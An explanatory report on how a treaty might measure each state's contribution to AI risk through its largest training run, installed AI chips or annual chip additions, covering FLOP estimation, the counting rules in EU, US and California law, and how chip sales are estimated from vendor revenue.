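# Largest training runs, installed AI chips and annual chip additions as measures of a state's AI risk

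## Chips, training runs and a state's contribution to risk

Compute means the computing work that goes into making and running artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or the machinery available to do that work. Some laws already treat it as a rough sign of how dangerous an AI model might be. An international treaty could apply the same idea to states, placing heavier duties on those whose compute adds more to catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The treaty would then need a figure for each state, which could be the size of its largest training run, the number of AI chips it has, or the number it adds each year. These three measures can rank the same two states in opposite order, even though they all come from the same hardware.

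### What the chips do

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many simple multiplications and additions at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which had a release price of $34,000 in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing AI uses. At full load, a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. To train a leading model, operators wire thousands of chips together in data centres.

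The first of the chips' two uses is training. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. In training, the chips run text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve its outputs. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Developers do many small runs as experiments and abandon some large ones. The run that produces the finished model is called the final training run.

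The other job is inference, which means running the trained model to answer a question or write some code. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular service has to produce billions of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that inference already took up most AI compute, based partly on an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload. Many chips can do either job, so you can't tell from a count of a state's chips what the state is using them for.

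A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and the size of a training run in total FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an A100, Nvidia's flagship chip before the H100, which has a rated speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

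### Why anyone would measure compute

One reason compute can indicate a state's contribution to AI risk is that more compute tends to go with more capable models. Researchers have found scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task falls predictably as training compute rises. Developers have acted on this by spending heavily on compute. The compute behind notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, as Sastry and colleagues report, while the computing a dollar could buy doubled only every two years or more. Developers made up the difference with bigger and more expensive clusters.

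Training compute is linked to risk only indirectly. More compute lowers a model's error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model tends to be more dangerous, because people can misuse it for worse things and will rely on it more widely. Heim and Koessler, who set out this chain, say that every link in it is loose, so training compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". One clear exception is AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, points out that it reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A specialised model with dangerous abilities, trained with that little compute, would hardly register on any measure of compute.

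The other reason is practical. Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and skilled people. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public, and it is very hard to say how much talent a country has. Chips are physical objects. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes compute the easiest of the inputs to govern, and their case rests on four properties:

- Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needed permits and a grid connection.
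- Access is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment.
- The quantity is measurable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed.
- Few companies supply the hardware. By Epoch AI's account one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs, and three companies make most of the high-speed memory.

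Satellite images are a limited way to find a state's AI chips. A state could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though this would cost more. Most large data centres hold ordinary servers, and a satellite image of the building won't show whether it holds AI chips instead, much less whether they are training a model or serving one.

The main argument for measuring chips and training runs is that training a leading model is much harder to hide than running one. A finished model is a file that thieves can steal or the developer can publish, and running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it did. After a theft or release, no authority could realistically find every copy. Regulating only the use of finished models, as most product regulation does with other products, would therefore be hard to enforce.

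### Why a treaty might grade duties by contribution

Common but differentiated responsibilities is a principle of international environmental law, best known from the climate treaties. It holds that all states share a duty to deal with a common problem, but that the extent of each state's duty depends on how much it has contributed to the problem and how much it can do about it.

The case for borrowing the principle starts from how unevenly AI compute is distributed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an estimate, based on customs and production data, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. If a treaty imposed the same inspections everywhere, inspectors would spend most of their time in places with nothing to inspect, and small states would have good reason not to sign. If the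 treaty's duties were light enough for all the small states to accept, they would probably be too light for the United States and China, the two states that matter most.

Compute may also indicate a state's ability to pay. Heim and Koessler note that the cost of a training run scales with its compute, so a rule based on compute falls on developers who can afford to comply. They are writing about companies, but the point plausibly applies to states too.

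This has two problems, though neither seems fatal. Light duties could attract the next big data centre to a state, so grading could move the danger around instead of reducing it. The analogy with climate is also imperfect. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whoever emits it, but the risk from an AI chip depends on its use. It might only be used to recommend films, or it might help train the most dangerous model in the world. Any measure of contribution based on compute has this limitation.

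### The three measures and how they connect

The largest training run is measured as the number of operations, in FLOP, used by the biggest final training run attributed to a state in a given period. Because the measure counts only that run, a state that trains ten models of the same size gets the same figure as a state that trains one model of that size.

The installed stock is the number of working AI chips attributed to a state at a given date. Chips differ a lot in speed, so the stock is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated speed. An A100 is about 0.32 H100-equivalents.

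Annual additions are the chips that join the stock during a year, also measured in H100-equivalents. They are a flow, whereas the stock is the quantity at a given date. Gross additions count every new chip, while net additions subtract retirements, which are chips that fail or that their owners take out of use.

Each definition uses or depends on the word "attributed". Deciding whether to attribute a chip to the state where it is located, its owner's state or its user's state is a separate problem.

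Two identities tie the measures together. The first gives the size of a training run:

*training operations = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time*

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data to move through memory and some calculations can't start until others finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts utilisation at 20% to 60% for language models and the length of a leading run at two to four months.

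Take 100,000 H100s, a number that a single site first reached in July 2024, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its cluster in Memphis. Each has a rated speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Suppose they run at 35% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

*100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

Erben and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a seventh as much.

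The same chip can have more than one rated speed. Nvidia's specifications list 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training, which is twice the figure above. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for models in which many parameters are zero. Nvidia (2022) described sparsity as doubling the standard rate, which is the rate the example uses. Halving the precision to 8 bits doubles the speed again, so two correct figures for the same chip's rated speed can differ by a factor of four.

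Utilisation and run length are also uncertain. The same cluster performs 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it runs at 20% utilisation for 60 days, and 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it runs at 60% for 120 days. Someone who knows exactly how many chips a run used can therefore estimate its size only to within a factor of about six.

The second identity is ordinary bookkeeping:

*stock this year = stock last year + gross additions − retirements*

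The gap between a state's gross and net additions depends on how fast its additions grow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and that a chip typically lasts three to six years. If a state's additions grow at that rate and its chips all last five years, this year's additions make up about 61% of its stock, and its retirements equal only 1% of its additions. Gross and net additions are then nearly equal, and most of the stock was bought very recently. If additions instead stay level for long enough, they settle at 20% of the stock and retirements cancel them out, so net additions are zero even though the state still buys as many chips as before.

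The identities also show that a state's stock of chips only weakly constrains its largest run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database launched. The 90-day run above takes 9 million chip-days, about one six-hundredth of what 15 million H100s could supply in a year. A state can have many chips without doing a large run, or use nearly all its chips for one.

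### Two invented states

Arden has 120,000 H100-equivalents, including 20,000 it bought this year. It has put 100,000 of them in one cluster and carried out the run in the example. Belmar began the year with 650,000, added 400,000 and retired 50,000, so it now has a million. Its companies use nearly all of them to serve other people's models to customers. The biggest model anyone trained there took 2,000 chips for 30 days at the same utilisation.

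| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Installed stock (H100-equivalents) | 120,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Gross annual additions (H100-equivalents) | 20,000 | 400,000 |

Arden contributes 150 times as much to AI risk as Belmar when measured by largest training run. Belmar contributes eight times as much as Arden when measured by installed chips, and twenty times as much when measured by gross annual chip additions. A treaty that placed heavier duties on the state with the higher figure would burden Arden under the first measure and Belmar under the other two.

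It isn't obvious which row they should pick. If the danger comes from new abilities that appear first in the largest models, Arden poses the greater risk. But Belmar could repeat Arden's run in about 18 days with half its own chips, if it had the engineers and had linked the chips closely enough to work on one model. Belmar could also run far more copies of a dangerous model than Arden could, including a model stolen from Arden.

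A measure used in a treaty must rise and fall with the risk a state contributes, and a state must not be able to lower the measure without lowering that risk. A measure could meet the first condition for years, while nobody had a reason to manipulate it, and then fail the second as soon as treaty duties depended on it.

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a reasonably good measure for regulating models, because it correlates with risk and because a developer who cuts it, with the same algorithms, gets a weaker model. This reasoning applies less neatly to states. Suppose the treaty assigns training runs by location, and Arden's leading developer rents half of Belmar's chips to train its next model. The figure for Arden's largest training run then drops to that of the largest run still done in Arden, but the developer's model is just as capable as if it had been trained there.

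## Counting the largest training run

Arden's figure of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP came from an invented chip count, utilisation rate and number of days. For a real training run, developers often keep at least one of these secret. Analysts can estimate the total FLOP either from the model and its data or from the chips that trained it. If a developer has published enough, they can do both and compare the results.

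### Two ways to estimate a run

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the chips first run the text forward through the model to get a prediction. Every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass costs two operations per parameter. The chips then work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

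*training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

*6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The formula leaves out some work, mainly the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed count that includes this work and gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the formula's estimate is only slightly too low here.

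The formula for training compute should include only the parameters a model uses for each token. A dense model like Llama 3.1 uses all of its parameters for every token, while newer mixture-of-experts designs use only some of them. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token takes about as much compute to train, per token, as a dense model with 50 billion.

The second method uses the chip identity from the previous section. Meta's 16,384 H100s have a combined rated speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The same low and high guesses as for Arden's cluster (20% utilisation for 60 days, 60% for 120 days) give a range of 1.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first method's answer lies inside this range, and at 40% utilisation the chips would need about 68 days to reach it, which is an ordinary length for a leading run. The two methods therefore agree, although a range this wide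 made disagreement unlikely.

A better test uses models whose developers published enough information for both calculations. Erben and colleagues looked at 23 such models and found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that the regulator take the geometric mean. A large gap between the two would be a reason to look for omitted operations.

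The chip method has a big practical advantage for a treaty because a cloud company or an inspector can check how many chips ran and for how long without learning the model's design or the size of its dataset, which developers guard more closely. But the method measures everything the chips did. If a rule counts some kinds of work and exempts others, and both ran on the same chips, an inspector can't use the chip logs to separate them.

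### Models whose makers disclose little

Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP had 33 entries in mid-2025. Epoch AI rated nine of its compute estimates as high-precision, none of them for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight entries had no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI listed these eight because of how well they performed and how many chips their makers had. It named 22 more models that it thought were below 10²⁵ FLOP but couldn't rule out.

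Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, defines three grades of confidence. Each has an error band that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

- *Confident* means within a factor of 3 either way. The developer reported the figure, or reported enough that the analyst had to assume very little.
- *Likely* means within a factor of 10. The analyst had to resolve some ambiguity, such as which number format the chips used.
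- *Speculative* means within a factor of 31. The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for facts that the developer never reported.

These bands are very wide for a number that might decide a state's duties. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, is 1.5 × 10²⁶ and is speculative, so the band runs from about 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁷. That band is probably too wide in this case, since Epoch AI's reasoning about the model suggests a figure between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. But even the narrower range includes 10²⁶, the level of two of the three legal thresholds discussed below.

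When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows, and finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. It then takes the median over all the benchmarks available. To test this method, Epoch AI hid the known figure for one model at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1 405B, where the known figure was 3.8 × 10²⁵, and 4.6 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, where the known figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

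Epoch AI does not use the method on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their scores depend partly on compute spent after training.

Inferring compute from capability seems a bad way to produce a treaty figure, even where it is accurate. A developer with unusually efficient methods gets a figure that is too high. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

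Disclosure was better a few years ago, though never complete. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) had compute figures for 44 of the 70 notable models of 2023. By 2025, according to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. The public record for 2026 still rests on outside estimates. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts the highest of Epoch AI's estimates up to August 2026 and warns that the figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change.

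Developers know how much compute they use because it is one of their largest costs. A treaty body with the right to request those figures would be in a far better position than Epoch AI to measure the largest training run, but it would still have to specify which computation developers should include in the total.

### What belongs in the count

Developers train a modern model in several stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers make it useful by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

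Everyone counts pre-training compute, and in 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only that. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so including it would have changed the total little. They also pointed out that other companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and nobody would want to re-measure its compute each time.

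The first of these arguments has weakened. According to a 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. By the same account, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. If so, counting only pre-training would miss a larger share of the training compute with each new model.

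Much of the remaining compute goes into making training data. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, meaning text that another model wrote. GPT-4o wrote most of the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4. The essay estimates that counting the compute used to generate this data would add about 25% to phi-4's pre-training compute, and calls this a relatively extreme example.

The gap can be far bigger when a model generates its own training data. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting the search therefore makes the total more than 500 times larger. AlphaGo Zero is an old system and not a language model, but reinforcement learning for reasoning is broadly similar in that the model generates many attempts and then learns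 from them.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is a harder case because the student's total could include the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Including the teacher's training would raise DistilBERT's total to about 103% of the teacher's compute.

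Leaving the teacher's compute out of a distilled model's total often makes no difference to a state's largest training run. The teacher is usually the larger run, so if both runs belong to the same state, the teacher already sets that state's figure. For example, Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, but anyone looking for the largest American run would consider Behemoth anyway. The exclusion matters when the teacher belongs to another state or when its developer has never disclosed it.

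Reward models, which developers train separately to score answers during reinforcement learning, pose a similar but smaller problem. A good one can make a large difference to what the main model learns, but there is little public information about how much compute they take.

Erben and colleagues propose a test for all these cases. An operation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search would count, because its value depended on how well the system played at the time. Most synthetic data would not, because a developer can reuse it for other models, just like human-written text. They add that an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a dataset are synthetic, let alone which model wrote them. The test is sensible, but it would exempt a lot of compute that developers spend solely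 to improve a model.

### Three laws and their counting rules

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable and so to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

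The Act's preamble lists synthetic data among the things to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that developers count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, to train teacher and reward models, and to run experiments that only informed its staff. An operation counts the same whatever its number format, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

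President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, and to share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal threshold has replaced it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers above the threshold must publish reports on their models. Additional duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

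| | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold (operations) | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counted | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Counted | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Counts | Left out | Not named |
| Training the teacher model | Left out | Left out | Not named |
| Training reward models | Left out | Left out | Not named |
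| Status in late 2026 | In force, with fines | Revoked | In force |

The entries for the US order follow Epoch AI's reading of it.

In November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, described California as beginning to implement SB 53, with basic choices such as which companies to cover still unsettled. From 2027, a state agency must report every year on whether the threshold needs to change (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws since SB 53 was enacted. All three laws could lose force if Congress adopts a bill like the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

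A hypothetical model illustrates how much the counting rules matter. Its pre-training took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its reinforcement learning took a fifth, and generating its private synthetic data a quarter, of the pre-training compute. Its developer also distilled it from a teacher model whose training took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| What the rule counts | The model's figure (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.0 × 10²⁵ |
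| Plus reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Plus synthetic data | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Plus the teacher's training | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

This model falls just below 10²⁶ under the US order's counting rule but would exceed it under the EU's. Including the teacher would bring the total to more than four times 10²⁶. None of the laws uses the count in the last row.

The rules can also differ by a lot when a developer combines models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and combines them into one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the combined model counts as 10²⁶ FLOP, because the developer must add up the compute behind all the parameters it reuses. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, or 10²⁵ FLOP, because they think combining models adds less capability than the total compute would imply.

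Heim and Koessler thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the largest runs were growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a legal threshold, since if a counting rule keeps one model below it, the model's successor will probably exceed it. The method matters more for a treaty that compares states. If duties rise in proportion to the measured compute, a state can cut its duties by 20% by winning an argument about synthetic data. Setting duties in wide brackets, such as one for each power of ten, would make most of these arguments pointless, except for states near the edge of a bracket.

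### What taking the maximum does

Once each run has a figure, the national measure uses only the highest, so one project can set the figure for a whole country. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, the largest American run was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the next largest with a figure was Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Without Grok-3, the American figure would have been about a third as high, although the country would have had nearly the same chips, engineers and companies.

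Taking the maximum also makes estimation errors worse, because it favours estimates that are too high. Suppose a state has ten models, each trained with exactly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and analysts estimate each one separately, with errors that stay within a factor of three 90% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the highest estimate will typically be near 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost three times the true figure. A state with only one such model has no such bias, so a second equal run tends to raise the estimated maximum without changing the true one.

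However, a state's largest run may be secret. Epoch AI can only list models that the public knows about, and it learns of them some time after training ends. It thinks the largest models usually become public, but a treaty would have to account for the exceptions. A single hidden run can make a state's figure wrong, whereas in a measure that added up all training, it would only make the total somewhat too low.

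The treaty would also have to specify the period over which it counts training runs. If it counts the largest run ever, the figure can never fall, and a state that stopped training large models would keep its heavy duties permanently. If it counts the largest run of the past year, the figure can fall while the state's models improve. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

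Erben and colleagues think a developer can be reasonably sure that a model will cross a threshold one to three weeks before the main pre-training begins, though they had little public information to go on. The AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. A treaty could use a similar rule, and inspectors would then hear about a large run near its start. But they would get only the planned figure, and the developer might abandon the run after a month or extend it because the model was still improving.

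The final figure would take another two to four months of pre-training, followed by post-training. Training may also have no clear end, because some developers keep training a model after they release it. The treaty would therefore have to set a date for the count to stop, or define when an updated model becomes a new one.

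## Counting installed chips and annual additions

Chips are in one way easier to count than training runs, because the count doesn't depend on what the chips compute. It therefore doesn't require deciding how to treat synthetic data or teacher models. But chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell or where the chips end up. They do publish revenue, because investors demand it, so most estimates of the installed stock start from revenue and convert it to a number of chips.

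### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. Those five companies designed the large majority of the world's AI compute. For a given chip model and quarter, the basic calculation is:

*H100-equivalents = (revenue ÷ average price) × (chip's rated speed ÷ H100's rated speed)*

The stock is the sum of the estimates for every chip model and quarter. In one quarter in early 2022, for example, Nvidia earned about $1.77 billion from the A100 at roughly $12,000 a chip, so it sold about 148,000 of them. At 0.32 H100-equivalents each, these make about 47,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 60,000. Most of Epoch AI's intervals are a little wider, extending a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

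Nvidia's chip sales are the easiest to estimate because the company reports its revenue from AI compute every quarter. In the year to January 2025, this revenue was $102.3 billion. Nvidia doesn't regularly split the figure by chip, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides it using remarks in the company's earnings reports. For instance, Nvidia disclosed that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of that year. Chip prices come from press reports and analysts and are less certain. The 2024 range for the H100 and its upgraded version, the H200, is $25,000 to $32,000.

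The assumed price makes a big difference to the estimated number of chips. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that the company had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. But You and colleagues assign $126 billion in revenue to those chips, which would mean 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

Their finished model gives 4.3 million, close to Huang's figure. For Blackwell it gives 2.54 million, compared with Huang's 3 million. (He said 6 million, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately.) If Huang's numbers are exact, the model's total chip count is only 2% too low, because the two errors nearly cancel. Its total compute is about 7% too low, because the undercounted Blackwell chips have roughly 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100. That is still very good for an outside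 estimate. It isn't a fully independent test, though, since You and colleagues raised their H100 prices slightly after an earlier version produced more chips than Nvidia had disclosed.

Estimating Google's chips takes more guesswork. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and custom processors probably made up 65% of that, or $13 billion. You et al. assign roughly $12 billion of this to Google. They have no price list, so they estimate what each TPU costs to make and add Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For the TPU v7, which entered production in 2025, this method gives a price of $12,000, while one research firm had put it at $8,000.

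They also have to guess which TPU versions Google was buying. In January 2026 You and colleagues revised their model, mainly because experts had told them that Google switches to new versions faster than they had assumed. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

For Huawei, You and colleagues rely on other analysts' counts of its Ascend chips rather than on revenue. These counts differ widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected 350,000 of each, and the US Commerce Department gave a total of 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely in China. For their own estimate, You and colleagues chose 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, mostly following SemiAnalysis because its work was the most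 detailed. This makes 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

That interval looks too narrow. At the same speeds per chip, Bernstein's counts would come to about 390,000 H100-equivalents, below the interval's lower bound. The Commerce Department's counts would come to less than 160,000 even if every chip were a 910C.

Epoch AI is least confident in its estimate for Amazon. Satellite images and company statements suggest that two sites hold about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and Epoch AI assumes that these are about half of all those Amazon has deployed.

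Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with around 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025. The sales database launched in January with a total of more than 15 million. Some of the increase is new chips, but the TPU revision probably accounts for about a million of it.

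### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

To convert chips into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. It excludes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the headline rate. It chose 8-bit operations because it believes developers now widely use them for inference and, at the major companies, for training. On this scale, a TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

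Converting chips to a common unit of compute is better than counting them. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the compute it shipped doubled because more of the chips were powerful ones. Counting every chip equally under a treaty would have missed much of that increase.

But a chip's usefulness also depends on having enough memory to hold the model and fast links to other chips, which often matter more for inference than rated speed does. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but the database counts them as the same chip because Nvidia doesn't report their sales separately and their other specifications are similar. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew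 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

This matters for comparing states because they don't all have the same chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with American export controls that limited chips' computing speed. It has about 15% of the H100's rated speed but more memory, so it is much better at running models than its rating implies. Analysts think Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips count as about 150,000 H100-equivalents, which may be fair for training but is too low for running models.

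Rated speed may overstate how much compute Huawei's chips provide. By that measure, they overtook Nvidia's in 2025 as China's main source of AI compute, but Epoch AI cautions that their real performance may differ. Chips with immature software spend more time idle. If one state's operators achieve 20% utilisation and another's achieve 40%, the second state gets twice as much computation from the same number of H100-equivalents.

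Chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic are also a problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a companion database, compares their 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, so they count for half of what they would in a 16-bit comparison. Few new chips have this limitation, so the effect on today's totals is probably small.

### Chips sold, running and retired

The installed stock includes only working chips, but the databases count sales. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The assembler then has to build the servers and ship them to the buyer. The buyer still has to install them, which Epoch AI thinks can take weeks or months.

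A delay of a few months between sale and operation matters because the stock is growing so fast that the latest few months of sales are a large part of it. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock two months ago was 82% of today's, and the stock five months ago was 61%. So if chips start running two to five months after the vendor records the sale, only about 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. The length of the delay is an assumption, but even a one-month delay would mean that nearly 2 million were not yet running.

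The delay between buying chips and powering them affects national shares mainly because some states take much longer than others to build data centres and connect them to the grid. If a state's purchases grow 3.3-fold a year and its chips wait a full year for power, it is running only 30% of the chips it has bought. A treaty could reasonably count the other 70% too, since the state will be able to use them soon, but its text should make this explicit.

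Retirement matters much less for now because most installed chips are recent. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total, but with the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, that total would be only about 3% too high even if every chip failed after three years.

The error would be much larger for a single state whose purchases had stalled, for example because export controls cut off most of its supply. Its cumulative purchases would stay high while its working stock shrank.

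The sales records begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three companies. They therefore omit some older chips that still work, which causes a small error in the opposite direction.

### Three estimates of national shares

Epoch AI has assigned chips to states in three ways, and its estimates of China's share range from 5% to 15%.

| Method | United States | China | Which chips count |
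|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners, end of 2025 | No national total | Just over 5% | Those its companies own |
| Customs records and domestic production, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Those that ended up in the country |
| Known clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Those in large clusters found in the country |

The first method divides the sales estimates among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' reports and capital spending. China's share is easier to estimate than most buyers' because Nvidia and AMD made special versions of their chips to comply with the export controls. Epoch AI infers that nearly all of these chips, and nearly all of Huawei's, went to Chinese companies. That gives China just over 5% of the world's compute, or about a million H100-equivalents. Using Bernstein's count of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2025 would lower the estimate by about an eighth.

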